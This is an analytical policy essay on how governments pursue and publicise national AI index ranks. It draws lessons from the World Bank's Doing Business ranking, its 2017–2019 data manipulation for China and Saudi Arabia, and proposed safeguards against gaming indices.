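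Saudi Arabia's government launched a national AI strategy in October 2020, aiming to be among the top 15 countries in AI by 2030, as Sharma reported in *Saudi Arabia unveils national strategy for data and AI*. Access Partnership's *Introducing Saudi Arabia's National Strategy for Data and AI* describes the aim as a top-15 place in developing and applying AI, and mentions no index. Without a named index, the government can cite whichever ranking places it highest.

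The strategy published by the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), *National Strategy for Data & AI* (2020), sets more precise rank targets for 2030, aiming for the top ten of the Open Data Index and the top 20 for peer-reviewed AI publications. It also has targets that paperwork alone can't meet, such as 5,000 AI experts and 75 billion riyals (about $20 billion) of investment.

In 2024 Saudi Arabia rose from 31st to 14th in the Global AI Index, according to Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia ranks 1st for government strategy in Global AI Index 2024* (2024). It came first for government strategy and 60th for talent. Its strategy score probably doesn't explain the rise, because it had also come first for strategy in 2023.

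Investment may explain part of it, since Saudi Arabia came seventh for its commercial AI ecosystem. Changes to the index may explain some of the rest. Tortoise expanded the list from 62 to 83 countries that year, and in the same edition the United Arab Emirates rose 22 places for research and 30 for development, which are very large improvements for a single year.

Other governments publicise their ranks. Kazakhstan's Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development highlighted the country's rise from 76th to 60th in the 2025 Oxford Insights index, according to The Diplomatic Insight's *Kazakhstan Emerges as Central Asia's Leader in AI Readiness*. The ministry attributed the rise to stronger institutions, better digital infrastructure and more use of AI in public services. However, Oxford Insights added a resilience pillar in that edition, so the new method may account for some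 of the rise.

Publicity can also make a result sound better than it is. In 2024 Stanford listed Saudi Arabia among the first countries with a national AI strategy. Saudi Gazette's *Stanford lists Saudi Arabia among the first countries* (2024) called this a ranking that confirmed the success of Vision 2030, the kingdom's development plan. But publishing a strategy early is not evidence that the plan worked.

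Levy Yeyati argues that governments "invest for the index" instead of for their citizens. There is good evidence that some governments set rank targets and advertise their ranks, but much less that rankings determine their spending. He writes that the United Arab Emirates set up AI ministries and recruited foreign talent partly to climb innovation rankings, but a government that only wanted an AI industry might do the same. He also reports that several Latin American countries published AI strategies, often in English, to become more visible in indices, even where they had almost no budget to carry them out. He calls this evidence anecdotal. His Saudi example is better supported, although he wrongly dates the 2020 strategy to 2024.

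### The Doing Business precedent

The best evidence on how governments respond to rankings comes from the World Bank's Doing Business reports, which scored countries on how quick and cheap their regulations made it to run a company. The Bank began ranking all countries in 2006. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) examined 51 news stories from 2016 that cited senior officials from 26 countries. Officials from half of those countries had publicly committed to reaching a specific rank. Russia's government wanted to rise from 120th in 2011 to 20th in 2018, and Kazakhstan's wanted to be in the top 30.

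More than 50 governments had committees that used the indicators to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014 their countries made 2.7 relevant reforms a year, compared with 1.2 in other countries. Each reform moved them up about 1.03 places, compared with 0.55 places elsewhere, which suggests that the committees chose reforms that would improve their rank. But governments that set up committees may already have been keener on reform.

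The ranking itself seems to have had a modest effect. After 2006, starting a business cost about 5% less than the existing trend would predict and took about 2% fewer procedures. Both estimates are only weakly significant. The Bank had published data and partial lists before 2006, so the effect of the full ranking is hard to isolate.

Doshi and colleagues also ran an experiment with 150 American investment professionals. All saw the same four economic figures for an unnamed country. One group also learned that it ranked 30th in Doing Business, another that it ranked 130th, and a control group saw no rank. On a seven-point scale, people who saw the rank of 130th were about one point less willing to recommend investing than the control group. The rank of 30th raised willingness by 0.15 points, which could easily be due to chance.

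If AI rankings work the same way, they put the most pressure on countries near the bottom. The United States and China are near the top of most AI capacity rankings, so they would face little pressure, although they matter most for AI risk.

Doing Business scores could also improve without much change for real companies. The Bank asked local experts how long procedures would take for a hypothetical company that followed every rule. An outside review for the Bank, *Doing Business* (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021), reports that their estimates of the time needed to start a business had almost no correlation with the times actual companies gave. Counts of AI laws have the same weakness if nobody checks enforcement.

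### How the scores were changed

The pressure also reached the people who calculated the scores, according to *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021). In October 2017, China was about to fall from 78th to 85th in the next report. Chinese officials had complained about the country's rank, and the Bank was negotiating with its member countries for more capital.

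Aides to the Bank's president asked staff to calculate China's rank with Hong Kong's data included. Managers dropped that idea, and a small group looked for data points that left some room for judgement. They changed three, which raised China's score by nearly a point and put it back in 78th place. The investigation found that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, had become directly involved in the effort. She "fundamentally" disagrees with the findings about her role, according to niepelt.ch's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*.

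Two years later, staff changed Saudi Arabia's data so that it would replace Jordan as the most improved economy. The Bank was selling Saudi Arabia advice at the time, some of it on subjects that Doing Business measured. Nine of the 15 staff on the team told the Bank's auditors that managers had pressed them to manipulate data, and eight had complied, according to Alfaro and colleagues.

Machen and colleagues say that their findings do not imply improper conduct by government officials. But Bank staff told Alfaro and colleagues that they believed officials in several countries had instructed local experts on how to answer the questionnaires.

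The World Bank (2020) published corrections to its Doing Business reports for four countries in December 2020. China should have ranked 85th in the 2018 report, and Saudi Arabia should not have been the top improver in the 2020 report, according to BloombergQuint's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data*. The World Bank (2021) ended Doing Business in September 2021.

No one seems to have investigated an AI index in a comparable way, so the lack of known manipulation is only weak evidence that none has occurred. A one-point change would matter in Stanford's tool because the scores below the top three are close together.

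### When rankings help

Rankings can also lead to useful reforms. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group reports in *Shining a Light?* that a poor Doing Business rank could get the attention of a country's leaders and prompt them to ask the Bank for help. Doshi and colleagues argue that leaders can use an outside ranking to overcome opposition at home, such as from officials who profit from red tape. The share of countries requiring fewer than six procedures to start a company rose from 13% in 2002 to half by 2014, though some of this increase would have happened without a ranking.

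The benefit depends on whether the indicators cover a country's real problems. *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, a later study by the Independent Evaluation Group, drew on interviews with 20 World Bank specialists. Only 26% of the views they expressed favoured using the indicators to monitor reforms. The Group advises the Bank against making such indicators the explicit goal of its reform projects.

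An AI ranking could help a regulator argue for a larger budget, and it could lead governments to publish more data. Saudi Arabia's open data target is promising because the country plans to meet it by publishing government data by default. The target for AI publications is riskier, since a country can raise its count with many weak papers.

Rankings of competitiveness can also discourage oversight. One objective in the Saudi strategy is to pass "the most welcoming legislation" for data and AI businesses. Doing Business could also discourage regulation because it treated many rules as costs. After criticism, the World Bank removed labour rules from the ranking and stopped rewarding the lowest tax rates. A ranking of AI risk that counted recorded incidents against a country, as the AGILE Index does, could give officials a reason not to look for incidents.

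### Who pays for the indices

Alfaro and colleagues criticised the Bank for scoring countries while being paid to coach them on raising their scores. AI index publishers can have conflicts of interest too. The IMF and the OECD get most of their money from governments they score. Oxford Insights is a consultancy, and any consultancy that advises a government it also ranks has much the same conflict as the Bank had.

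A publicly funded index does not necessarily favour the country that paid for it. The AGILE Index, funded with Chinese public money, put China narrowly first in 2025, but the Global AI Innovation Index, from a Chinese state institute, puts the United States well ahead. Publishers should list their funders and government clients so that readers can at least look for a pattern of bias.

### Safeguards against gaming

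Some safeguards protect the people who supply the data. Alfaro and colleagues recommend keeping all experts anonymous, recruiting more of them and publishing their individual answers without names. Doing Business sometimes relied on only one or two experts for a topic. The Global Index on Responsible AI hired one local expert per country. A government would have only that person to pressure, and in a small country the expert could be easy to identify.

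Other safeguards limit what managers can change. In 2019 a manager introduced a planned change of method early after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. Publishers can prevent this by announcing each method before they calculate any results. Machen and colleagues also suggest keeping rankings within the team until they are final, having outsiders audit them and giving researchers the underlying data.

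Better indicators would make gaming less rewarding. The time a government takes to contain an incident is harder to game than the number of strategies it has. Outcome indicators can still be gamed, since a regulator could raise the share of models it tests by choosing the easy ones. The Independent Evaluation Group recommends updating indicators regularly, which would keep them relevant but make it harder to compare years.

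The most drastic safeguard is to stop ranking countries. Alfaro and colleagues recommended this for the World Bank's Doing Business report, as an earlier panel had in 2013. The Bank's management rejected the panel's recommendation because the ranking attracted interest and led to more detailed discussions. Without a ranking, governments would have less reason to game the data, but also less reason to reform.

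Minimum requirements for AI oversight could put much of the same pressure on governments as rankings do, because a government that failed one would still look bad. To meet a requirement that a regulator can legally demand access to a company's models, for example, a government would have to give a regulator that power.
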